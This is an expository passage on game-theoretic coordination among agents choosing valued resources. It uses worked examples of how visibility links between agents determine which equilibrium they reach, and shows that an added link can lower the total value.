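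The planner can even choose the optimal allocation, which then becomes the only equilibrium. This allocation is quick to compute when each agent chooses one resource. If any such equilibrium is acceptable, Collins and colleagues' method runs two rounds of best responses and then removes duplicates through chains of switches. For 1,000 agents with 11 options each, the calculation takes milliseconds.

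In one example, four agents can choose among resources worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, except that agent 4 cannot take the one worth 0.8. The goal is for agents 1 to 4 to take the resources in this order, for a total value of 3. Letting every agent see all the others would take 12 one-way links, but five are enough: agent 2 sees agent 1, agent 3 sees agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 sees agents 1 and 3.

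Adding a link can make the outcome worse. If agent 2 also sees agent 3, the two can settle the other way round, with agent 2 on the 0.7 resource and agent 3 on the 0.8 resource. Agent 4 doesn't see agent 2, so it also takes the 0.7 resource. No agent gains by switching, and the total value is 2.4, or 80 percent of the optimum.

Removing a link always destroys the chosen equilibrium. The agents may then settle with two of them on the same resource, or never settle. Collins and colleagues give an example of agents that never settle, in which three agents form a ring and each sees only the one before it. Each wants the most valuable resource unless the agent it sees has taken it. No set of choices satisfies all three, for the same reason as in the replication game on a one-way ring of three.
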